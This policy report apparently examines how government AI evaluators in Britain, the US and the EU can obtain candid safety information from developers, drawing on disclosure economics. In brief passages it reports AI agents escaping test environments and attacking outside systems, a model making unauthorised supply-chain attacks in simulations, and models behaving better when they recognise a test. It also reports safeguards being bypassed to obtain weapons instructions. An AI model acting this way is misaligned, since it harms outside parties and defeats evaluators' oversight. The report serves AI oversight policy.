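# How government evaluators can obtain candid safety information from AI developers

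## Who tests AI developers for governments, and where their interests diverge

A handful of companies, called *developers* in this report, train the most capable AI models. Several governments now have public bodies, called *government evaluators*, that test these models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. They check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether people can keep it under control. They often do *pre-deployment testing*, which means testing a model before it reaches customers or the public.

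The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this routine with the way AI companies largely police themselves. A government can buy a car to test, but an unreleased model is on its developer's computers, and an evaluator sees only what the developer chooses, or is legally required, to show. The evaluator therefore needs *candid safety information*, meaning a complete and accurate account of what the developer tested, how, and what it found, including results the developer would rather keep to itself.

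### The developers and the testers

The developers that come up most often are OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed testing agreements with the US government in May 2026, after which, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major American developer took part in voluntary pre-release testing.

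Britain was the first country to set up government testing of AI developers' models. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to give a government task force early access to their models, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The task force became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under either name). AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it has more than 100 technical staff. It may test the models that developers agree to share and advise ministers and companies on what it finds, but it cannot demand a model or block a release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on the developers'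 goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public tester and the company disagree about safety.

The American counterpart has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, allows it to make voluntary agreements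 with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that had not yet been released.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is different in kind because it can compel developers to cooperate. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents from developers, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the Act's *Article 92*, published by the European Commission, it can appoint independent experts and request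 access to a model, including its source code. The Office still starts with documents, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can evaluate a model itself where those have proved insufficient or where its scientific panel has raised an alert about a systemic risk.

Some evaluators are non-profits outside government. The best known is METR, a Californian research group that studies how much work AI models can do on their own. It can test any model on public sale, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased one.

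### What an evaluator wants to know

These bodies can find out some of what they want to know by testing. They can get the rest only from the developer's files or staff. Two terms help distinguish these kinds of information. *Safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. *Elicitation* is the effort made in a test to bring out the most a model can do, through better instructions, more attempts, extra tools and sometimes further training.

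| What the evaluator wants | What outside testing can show | What only the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Results with safeguards in place | How easily a skilled tester gets past them | Weaknesses it had already found |
| Results without safeguards | The model's underlying abilities, if the developer supplies such a version | Whether that version matches the one it will sell |
| How hard the developer tried | A gap between its scores and the evaluator's | The time, people and methods behind its scores |
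| Failed tests | Little about tests already run | Which tests went badly, broke down or never reached a report |
| Incidents | Little, unless a victim notices | What happened, and how often |
| Models used only inside the company | Nothing without access | Which models exist and what work they do |
| Release plans | Nothing | The date, the customers and the planned safeguards |

Outside testing works best for the items at the top of the table. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) says that AISI tested publicly available models in spring 2024 and found that even basic tricks got past their safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI had by then found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and had got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. Testers don't have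 to take anyone's word for a result like this, because obtaining the instructions shows that the safeguard failed.

A clean result is much weaker evidence, because the tester may have had too little time, used poor methods, or worked with a version whose safeguards hid what the model could do. NIST reported in May 2026 that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, which addresses the last problem, but developers decide whether to provide them.

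Testing cannot address the items lower in the table. The Commons committee listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of controls on internal use of models and of mandatory incident reporting. AISI could not fill either of these two gaps, however skilled its testers. For example, a tester can examine a model for weeks without learning that the company's engineers already use a stronger one.

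### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists describe this kind of dependence as a relationship between a *principal* and an *agent*. The principal relies on the agent to act or report on its behalf, but the agent knows more and has its own interests. For example, a car owner (the principal) cannot tell whether the brakes needed replacing, and the garage (the agent) earns more by replacing them.

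Two separate problems can arise. One is *hidden information*, which the agent knows and the principal does not. A developer exploits hidden information if it has seen its model give working advice on a pathogen and leaves this out of its report. The other is *hidden action*, which is conduct the principal cannot observe, and here that is mostly how carefully the developer tested. Suppose a developer gives one engineer an afternoon to see whether a model can write a computer virus, and the model fails. The developer can report the failure honestly, and nothing in its files will contradict the report, because nobody tested the model thoroughly enough to produce contrary evidence.

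A duty to hand over every result covers the pathogen case, where the company has a result to report, but not the case where it never runs the test. The duty may even discourage testing, since the company would have to report whatever it found. How far a well-designed rule can avoid this problem can be studied with formal models of disclosure, which start from the gap between what a company knows and what the government knows.

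Neither idea requires bad faith, and some false reports involve no concealment. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. If an evaluator had asked beforehand whether the tests were isolated, Anthropic might well have said yes and believed it. Penalties for lying would not have prevented that mistake, but a second check of the set-up might have.

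The public relies on its government to keep dangerous products in check, the government relies on its evaluator to explain what the models can do, and the evaluator relies on the developer. The government and the evaluator are therefore each an agent for one party and a principal to the next. Speaking to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter in which AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cannot check that judgement personally. Two days earlier he had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.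 Asking the companies directly bypasses the evaluator, but it leaves a prime minister without test results to check their answers against.

Interests can also diverge on the government side. TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often did not publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them. The same article noted that British ministers had reason not to antagonise companies that could expand the local industry or withdraw it. In Washington, CAISI tests models but is also meant to serve as industry's main point of contact in government and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An evaluator with these other duties may respond differently to a damning result about an American model than one that only tests. Whether such pressures have influenced any findings would have to be established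 separately for each institution.

### Tester, regulator, funder, customer

Governments deal with AI developers in at least four roles, and what a developer stands to gain or lose by talking depends on the role. As a *tester*, a government examines models and needs the developer's cooperation to do it well. As a *regulator*, it can require answers and punish the company for bad ones. As a *funder*, it pays for research, testing or computing power, and so may come to have a stake in the success of what it funds. As a *customer*, it buys models for its own offices and armed forces, which gives it leverage over the developer but may also make it dependent on the product.

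Britain has mostly been a tester, so Burnham's office could only ask companies to be transparent. His call for developers to be open about what they know and to report incidents quickly was a proposal for an international agreement. The EU is a regulator, and in late August 2026 its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, such requests must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies.

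Problems arise when one government holds several of these roles at once. In spring 2026 Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March because it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and that the president and the defence secretary had outlined a six-month phase-out of its tools across government. Two lawsuits were still under way. Nothing in that account suggests that information Anthropic gave CAISI was used in the dispute. But a company in this position has to wonder whether the testers will keep an unfavourable result to themselves, and that worry alone could make it more guarded.

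### Why a developer might keep quiet, and why it might talk

The most obvious reason for a developer to withhold a bad test result is that it could delay a launch while competitors go ahead. TIME pointed out that before AISI existed, the only organisations able to run such tests were companies with a market incentive to carry on whatever the results. Developers also have reason to keep test reports from competitors, who could learn what a model can do and get clues about when it will be released. Recording a known hazard can expose a company to liability, because a court or regulator may later read the record. Bad results also damage a company's reputation, even when it has handled them responsibly.

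The first serious quarrel between AISI's founders and the developers was over trade secrets. In 2023 British officials asked for model *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused outright. They had spent millions on protecting their models from theft, and giving the weights to one government would have invited requests from many others. Officials dropped the demand once they realized they could run their tests through a chat interface. The refusal was arguably more than self-interest, because a stolen model would endanger the public as well as the company.

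A developer may also hold back at its own government's request. In September 2026, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, October 2026).

Developers also benefit from being open with evaluators. Openness earns trust, which is worth money to a company whose customers have read about AI systems escaping their makers' control. It also brings expert help. NIST describes leading companies as working with CAISI voluntarily "for support in evaluating their most capable models". Some of that help is available nowhere else. A private company cannot easily test whether its model knows classified facts about weapons, since most of its staff may not know those facts, but CAISI's 2026 agreements allow testing in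 classified settings.

Finally, a careful developer may want rules that bind its rivals. Thorough testing takes time and money that a careless competitor saves, and a common requirement would remove that advantage. OpenAI asked US policymakers in 2026 to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. But it wasn't asking for a binding rule, and a company that only wanted more help with its own testing could have made the same request.

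These motives apply more to some items in the table than to others. Trust, expert help and classified knowledge are mostly reasons to let an evaluator test a model. They give a developer much less reason to mention an abandoned test or a stronger model it uses in-house, which an evaluator cannot discover alone. Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 shows that such facts do sometimes come out. But that case involved three outside organisations, any of which might have traced the intrusion itself. It also came about two weeks after an agent built on OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) describes both incidents. A developer would face far less pressure to disclose a failed test that harmed nobody outside the company.

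## What a developer will reveal when it knows more than the evaluator

Around 1980 economists began to work out when someone who knows more than the other party to a deal will share that knowledge. They wrote about salesmen, diamonds and boxes of apples, but a developer with an unreleased model and an evaluator deciding how strictly to treat it are in much the same position. What the developer will reveal depends a lot on whether the evaluator can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two groups. In the first, called *cheap talk*, the informed party can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. In the second, called *verifiable disclosure*, the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot lie.

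### Cheap talk

A developer that tells an evaluator "we consider this model low-risk", with no evidence or commitment attached, is engaging in cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the two sides want somewhat different things, the informed party reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the informed party reveals.

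Suppose a model's risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. The evaluator chooses how strictly to respond, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants its response to equal the risk. The developer wants the response to be 0.1 lower than the risk. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the response it wants. Both sides know about this 0.1 difference, which economists call the *bias*.

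Exact, honest reporting cannot last under these conditions. If the evaluator took precise figures at face value, a developer with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the response it wanted. Knowing this, the evaluator would add 0.1 to any figure it received. The developer would then report 0.4, and the evaluator would soon learn nothing from the figures.

Vaguer statements can survive. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", and the line between them lies at a risk of *a*. An evaluator that hears "low" knows the risk is somewhere between 0 and *a*, so it responds with the midpoint, *a*/2. If it hears "high", it responds with (1 + *a*)/2. For the line to hold, a developer exactly on it must be indifferent between the two words. That developer's ideal response is *a* − 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

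*a* − 0.1 = ½ × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2] = *a*/2 + 0.25

This gives *a* = 0.7. The evaluator responds to "low" with 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85.

A developer with a risk of 0.75 wants a response of 0.65. Saying "high" brings a response of 0.85 and saying "low" brings 0.35. Since 0.85 is closer to what it wants, the developer admits to a high risk purely out of self-interest. A developer with a risk of 0.65 wants 0.55, so it says "low" and gets the same response as a developer with a risk of 0.05. The evaluator still gains from listening, because hearing one of the two words reduces its average squared error from about 0.083 to about 0.031. A third word would be believable only if the bias, which is 0.1 here, were below about 0.083.

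With a bias of *b*, the line lies at 0.5 + 2*b*. As the bias grows, "low" covers more and more models, and at a bias of 0.25 the line reaches 1. Every developer then says "low", whatever the risk, and the evaluator learns nothing. The same is true of any larger bias. (The original proof that such equilibria exist contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired. The theorem itself was correct.)

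This distrust also hurts the developer. Its average loss over all possible risks is about 0.041 with the two words, but would be only 0.01 if the evaluator could always learn the exact risk. Before it knows how its model will turn out, a developer would therefore do better if it could commit in advance to something that made its reports believable.

The example relies on the developer wanting a stricter response when the risk is higher. That is plausible for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, since the developer's staff would live through it too. It is less plausible for a moderate weakness found a week before launch. A developer that wants the most lenient response whatever the risk will use whichever word gets it, so the evaluator learns nothing from the word. The example also assumes a single conversation that nobody can ever check. In practice, an evaluator deals with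 the same developer again on every new model, and some false statements come to light in between, so many real assurances fall between cheap talk and hard evidence.

### Evidence that can be withheld but not faked

The prediction changes completely if the developer holds evidence it cannot forge, such as logs the evaluator can verify. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds up to 100, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller says "at least six", buyers can conclude there are exactly six, because with seven the seller would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. Grossman showed that such a seller does best by telling the whole truth, even if it has a monopoly and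 doesn't depend on repeat business.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for what he called a persuasion game. One of his examples was a regulated firm facing a regulator. The interested party has several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any.

Suppose a developer's model has a hazard of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, each equally likely. The developer knows which and can prove it. The evaluator responds to the average hazard it expects, which every developer wants to be as low as possible.

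1. If all developers stay silent, the evaluator assumes the average, 0.5. The developer at 0.1 can do better by showing its results, so it does.
2. Silence now comes only from developers at 0.5 and 0.9, and the evaluator assumes 0.7. The developer at 0.5 can do better than that, so it also shows its results.
3. Only the developer at 0.9 is left. The evaluator treats silence as 0.9, and the worst developer gains nothing by keeping quiet.

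Economists call this process *unravelling*. Unlike cheap talk, it needs no common interest between the two sides, so even a developer that cares only about launching early would reveal everything. Grossman was interested in what this meant for disclosure laws. If his assumptions held, a government would only have to punish forgery and assume the worst when a developer stayed silent.

Several of those assumptions are doubtful for AI. Grossman considered only statements that buyers can understand and can verify with negligible effort or expense, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasted these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. "We tried hard to make the model misbehave and could not" is closer to the doctor's claim. Disclosure can also harm a developer, because test records may contain trade secrets. Suppose this harm is as bad for the developer as an extra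 0.25 of apparent hazard. The developer at 0.1 still discloses, since 0.35 is better than 0.5. The developer at 0.5 would end up at 0.75, which is worse than the 0.7 it gets by staying silent. Unravelling can therefore stop after one step, with the developers at 0.5 and 0.9 both silent and the evaluator unable to tell them apart.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats many such obstacles as a single cost, or sometimes a benefit, that only the discloser can see. It shows that uncertainty about this cost can lead disclosers to systematically reveal *bad* news. For instance, a developer might show an evaluator a bad result because it wants help with the problem. The evaluator would be wrong to treat every such admission as a sign of an unusually dangerous model.

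Milgrom's result also requires that the decision-maker can tell when something is missing. Otherwise, the interested party reports its most favourable data and leaves out the rest. Suppose a model fails a safety test half the time. A developer that runs the test three times has a one in eight chance of three clean passes. If it runs the test eight times and submits the best three results, the chance rises to about 86%. All three results are genuine, but they don't show how many times the developer ran the test, which the evaluator needs to know to detect this selection.

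Finally, the evaluator's scepticism must have consequences for the developer. AISI cannot block a release, so treating a silent developer as a 0.9 hurts that developer only if ministers, customers or investors act on the suspicion.

Experience in other markets suggests that these problems are common. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how buyers choose between AI systems of uncertain quality, notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. When nutrition labelling is voluntary, for example, makers of healthier food label their products, while makers of less healthy food often do not. The study predicts the same pattern in *model cards*, the documents in which developers describe their models, because developers can choose which scores to include.

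### When nobody knows whether the evidence exists

Unravelling also requires the evaluator to be sure that the developer has results to show. In 1985, the accounting theorist Ronald Dye examined what happens without that certainty.

Keep the three equally likely hazards, but suppose that half of all developers have no results, through no fault of their own. On average their models have a hazard of 0.5. The developers at 0.1 and 0.5 that do have results show them, and the developer at 0.9 stays silent. Silence now comes from two groups: the half with no results and the sixth with a hidden 0.9. The evaluator's best estimate is the average over both:

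(½ × 0.5 + ⅙ × 0.9) ÷ (½ + ⅙) = 0.6

The developer at 0.5 still prefers to disclose, because the evaluator would treat it as a 0.6 if it stayed silent, and 0.5 is better. The developer at 0.9 now has a good reason to stay silent, since it would also be treated as a 0.6. Three out of four silent developers have nothing to hide, and the evaluator cannot tell which one does.

The worst developer can hide more easily when more developers lack test results. If only a tenth of developers lack results, the evaluator rates a silent developer 0.8. If nine-tenths lack them, it rates a silent developer about 0.51, barely worse than average. So when the industry seldom tests for a hazard, the one company that has tested for it and found it can easily conceal the result. A leading developer's claim that it never tested for a familiar danger, such as help with cyberattacks, is hard to believe, but the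 same claim may well be true for a danger that researchers described only last month.

Public reporting shows a similar pattern. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that most of the world's largest companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a silent company that manages its risks well from one that does not manage them at all. Companies that do disclose risks get little credit and may attract criticism. The study covers large companies in general, not just AI developers. An evaluator with access to a model sees more than the public does, but faces the same ambiguity about anything it can't access.

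Developers without results also suffer, because the evaluator treats them as a 0.6 when their true average is 0.5. They would like to prove that they have none. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assume that no private auditor could certify this, since an auditor can't find out what a firm knows. They note that a state has stronger tools, including subpoenas and testimony under oath. An evaluator with these tools could make it harder for developers that withhold results to pass as developers that have none, and it would only need to establish that a test took place, not see the results.

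### The incentive not to test

A developer chooses whether to run a test, knowing what it will be required to do with the result. In Dye's account, by contrast, luck determines whether a developer has evidence.

Suppose a developer is free to launch without testing. The gains and losses below are relative to that option. A thorough test costs $3 million. It has a 0.7 probability of a clean result, which is worth $10 million because it reassures customers and officials, and a 0.3 probability of finding a hazard. If the developer has to disclose the hazard, it must delay the launch, which costs $50 million but saves $20 million in damages it would otherwise have expected to pay.

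If the developer may withhold a bad result, it launches anyway and loses only the cost of the test, so testing is worth 0.7 × 10 − 3 = +4. If it must disclose a bad result, testing is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (20 − 50) − 3 = −5. The developer will therefore test only if it may withhold a bad result. Under the disclosure rule, the evaluator gets no results, and the developer is telling the truth when it says it knows of no hazard.

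These figures assume that the developer cares only about expected profit, that a concealed hazard never comes to light, and that concealing it does not increase the damages. They also assume that nobody treats the developer's silence as a sign of a hazard. This last assumption is a problem because if every developer faced the same figures, every developer would test, and the evaluator could infer a hazard from any silence. Polinsky and Shavell avoid this problem by assuming that testing costs some firms more than others and that outsiders cannot see the cost. Some firms then never test, so firms with bad results can stay silent and "ride on the coattails" of those that know nothing.

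In Polinsky and Shavell's model, information about a product's risk is always worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. A firm that finds bad news can keep it secret, and a firm that doesn't test loses more by staying silent, because customers suspect it of hiding something. Firms therefore test more under a voluntary rule, but Polinsky and Shavell prove that such a rule can leave society better or worse off.

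This supports voluntary disclosure of AI hazards less than it appears to. In the model, the extra tests help society by showing that some products are safe, so that customers buy products they would otherwise have avoided. A government evaluator mostly wants to learn about hazards, and firms still suppress those findings under the voluntary rule. However, a developer that tests in private may fix what it finds. In the example above, it would quietly repair any hazard that cost less than 20 to fix, because the repair would save it 20 in damages. A government that values such repairs has some reason to tolerate private testing, even if it never learns the results.

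Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favourable to compulsion. He concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable when the seller gathers it. He drew a crucial distinction between foreknowledge and information that can raise the value of the thing for sale. If a test only lets a seller learn early what everyone will soon learn anyway, society loses little when the seller skips it. A test for whether a model can help make a pathogen is different, because someone can act on the result before any harm is done. In the case of AI, society therefore suffers a real loss when a disclosure rule discourages testing.

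One remedy is to require the test as well as the disclosure. In the example, a developer would comply once the expected penalty for launching without testing exceeded 5. If inspectors caught one evader in four, the fine would have to exceed 20. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government able to control testing perfectly should also require disclosure, but they doubt that regulators know enough to control testing that well. They note that American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

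A duty to test also does little good unless the evaluator can judge how thorough the elicitation was. Suppose a quick test costs 1 and catches only one hazard in three, and the evaluator cannot tell it from a thorough one. The chance of a clean result rises to 0.9, so even with full disclosure the quick test is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 − 1 = +5 to the developer, while the thorough test is still worth −5. The developer would therefore run the quick test and report the result in full.

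Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, found a similar effect in cheap talk when the informed party must first spend resources to get its information. A party does not spend them to learn details it would withhold. For instance, a developer that will only ever say "low" or "high" has no reason to find out whether its risk is 0.2 or 0.6. It can then tell the evaluator everything it knows, but it knows little about its risk.

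Higher liability, by contrast, makes it more expensive for a developer not to know its system's risks. In the example, testing under a disclosure rule becomes worthwhile for the developer once a delay saves about 37 in damages.

| Rule | Damages saved by a delay | If the test is clean (0.7) | If it finds a hazard (0.3) | Value of a thorough test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad results may stay secret | 20 | +10 | 0 | +4 |
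| Developer must disclose | 20 | +10 | −30 | −5 |
| Developer must disclose | 40 | +10 | −10 | +1 |
| Either rule | 60 | +10 | +10 | +7 |

Once the damages exceed the 50 that a delay costs, the developer would choose to delay, so it no longer matters whether the law requires disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell also find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent under *strict liability*, where a firm pays for any harm its product does, but this is because customers in their model know they will be compensated and stop caring about the risk. Under a *negligence* rule, where a careful firm pays nothing, the original problem returns.

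Liability has an upper limit, however, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a model helped someone cause an epidemic, the harm could exceed the value of any developer. The harm might also be impossible to trace to one company's model, in which case the developer would expect to pay very little.

Penalties for silence can also backfire. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller that owes buyers damages if it is found to have hidden what it knew. As the damages or the chance of detection rose, the seller disclosed less often. One explanation is that the buyers receive the damages, so a larger award makes them willing to pay more to a silent seller. A fine paid to the government would not have that effect, so the result is more a warning about how penalties are designed than a case against them. A government can also make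 reporting bad news less damaging to the developer, for example through leniency for self-reporting or contracts that pay for early warnings.

### Developers that sincerely disagree about the risk

A developer that hides nothing may still mislead an evaluator if it believes its AI system is safer than other people think. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this possibility. In the model, a single developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or try it first on a limited number of users. The system may harm people who never chose to use it. The developer is more optimistic about this harm than society is, and the government cannot observe how optimistic.

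Even without any disagreement, the developer is too eager to launch because it bears only its own share of the harm. If there are 99 other people in the economy, that share is one-hundredth. Suppose each use of the system brings in 10. The developer will launch if it expects each use to do less than 10 of harm to itself, but society as a whole would want the expected harm to each person to be below 0.1, so that the total across all 100 people is below 10.

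The standard economic remedy is to charge the developer for all the damage its system does. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this works if the developer and society hold the same beliefs and the developer can pay. It fails if the developer is more optimistic than society. Suppose a launch would earn 60, society expects it to do 100 of damage, and the developer expects 40. The developer expects to come out 20 ahead, so it launches despite facing full liability. Honest disclosure would not prevent this, because the developer sincerely expects damage of 40.

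The government could instead estimate the damage itself and charge the developer in advance. This can stop a harmful full launch, but it does not produce a trial of the right size. Optimistic developers see more to gain from a large trial, so the ideal charge is higher for them. Asking developers how optimistic they are doesn't help, because they would understate their optimism to lower the charge.

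Guerreiro and colleagues propose a solution that a regulator can use without finding out what the developer believes. If the expected harm is small, the regulator allows an immediate launch. Otherwise it orders a trial with a limited number of users, then approves or withdraws the system depending on the results. They prove that this achieves the best possible outcome within their model, even if the developer could not afford to pay for all the damage.

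The proof avoids most of the disclosure problem by assuming that everyone sees the information a trial produces, so the developer cannot run eight tests and submit only three. It also requires that the regulator can order a trial and forbid a launch, and it defines what is best by society's estimate of the risk, not the developer's.

In the model, the developer also wants trials that are too large, because every trial user pays and other people bear most of the harm. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, by contrast, firms may test too little because testing costs money and may reveal something unwelcome. Guerreiro and colleagues use "beta testing" for both public trials and attacks by hired experts, but the two give a developer very different incentives. Private testing before release earns nothing from customers, so the concern about too little testing applies more directly to it.

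Competition may make the problem worse. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper by Steven Callander and Hongyi Li on firms that understand a new technology better than their regulator does. In that model, more competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from the firms, and the regulator becomes less likely to approve beneficial innovations.

### Asking developers to stake money on their claims

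Regulators can also make false claims expensive for developers. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that can see only a model's outputs. A developer that wants to enter the market pays a fee and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the developer may earn, up to a cap, based on how its model performs in tests. The regulator designs the menu so that a developer whose model breaks the rules expects to lose money on every licence, while one whose model complies can expect to profit from at least one. Developers therefore decide whether to enter based on what they privately know about their models.

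In one version, the fee works like a stake in a series of bets. Suppose the rule is that a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests, the fee is 15 and the cap is 250. The stake grows by a tenth each time the model refuses a test request and shrinks to a tenth of its size each time the model complies. For a model that refuses exactly 90% of requests, the bets are fair, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If a model refuses 99%, the stake grows by an average of 9% per request, and 30 refusals in a row will take it to the cap. If a model refuses only 85%, the stake shrinks by an average of 5% per request, so a developer that knows this has no reason to pay the fee, whatever it tells the public.

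Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if every random mixture of two failing models also fails, as does every model exactly on the borderline. (Mathematically, the set of failing models must be convex and closed.) The rule about refusing 90% of requests qualifies, but a checklist often does not. Suppose a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests in biology and more than 90% in cybersecurity. A model that refuses 100% in biology and 84% in cybersecurity fails, and so does a model with the reverse scores. But a developer that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 92% in both fields and pass, without improving either model.

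The regulator can close this loophole by making the rule stricter, but then it also turns away some developers whose models comply. Safety evaluations usually cover several dangers, so developers and evaluators would run into this problem often. The regulator could avoid it by judging a weighted average of the scores, but then strength in one area could make up for weakness in another.

The experiments in the paper are small. In one, two image-recognition models were trained to distinguish land birds from water birds, using photographs in which 95% of the water birds appeared against water. The regulator wanted to exclude models that relied on the background. The fee was 15 and the cap 250, as in the example above. The licence for the model trained to avoid this shortcut rose in value to the cap, while the other model's licence never earned back the fee. In a simulation with three forbidden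 patterns of results, a developer that mixed them in equal parts obtained a licence from a regulator that checked only for each pattern separately, but not from one that also ruled out mixtures.

These results depend on the developer knowing how its own model behaves and on the licence controlling what it earns from that model. If a launch would bring in another 500 from investors or sales abroad, losing a fee of 15 would not deter the developer. The tests also have to resemble real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the developer would win bets it ought to lose, and a failure that occurs once in a million requests will probably not appear in a few hundred test requests. The bets cover only models that a developer submits, so it could win every bet while using a more dangerous model inside the company.

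## Voluntary access agreements and what developers have shared under them

Singh and colleagues' licence scheme needs a regulator that can charge a fee and keep a model off the market. AISI and its American counterpart can do neither, and rely instead on agreements that let them test a model before release. Developers honour these agreements because they find them useful or fear the consequences of refusing.

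### One test, step by step

A test starts when a developer tells the evaluator that a new model is coming. The developer decides when to do this, and may not do it at all if it plans to use the model only inside the company. It also chooses which version to supply, and NIST reports that this is often one with reduced or removed safeguards. Developers may keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so the version the evaluator tested may differ from the one customers get.

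The developer sets the launch date, which limits the time for testing. Outside testers have had more than 20 working days before some releases, less than a week before others, and sometimes no access until after the release. A short window rules out slower tests. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes two kinds of test that take longer than asking a chatbot a list of questions. One measures how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do. The other tests *agents*, AI systems that make longer-term plans and use tools such as web browsers.

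The evaluator chooses the tests. In spring 2024 the AI Security Institute's tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models' ability to act on their own. The evaluator has reason to keep its questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. In the United States, experts from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, so a developer may never learn exactly what the testers asked.

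Afterwards, the evaluator decides how much to tell the developer. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its agreements, and a developer can only fix a weakness it knows about. The developer then decides whether to add safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead without changes, and the evaluator cannot insist on any of these.

Evaluators publish their results last, if at all. The AI Security Institute withholds sensitive results but publishes some unflattering ones. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. CAISSI, by contrast, had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to the Associated Press.

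Throughout this process the developer shares a model, and it shares its own test records only if it chooses to.

### British access since Bletchley

Sunak obtained his early-access pledges a few months before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, 28 countries and the European Union agreed there that testing should address potentially harmful abilities. Developers at the summit also accepted that governments should have a role in testing models before and after release. But they did not settle when access would start, which version they would supply, or what they would say about their own tests.

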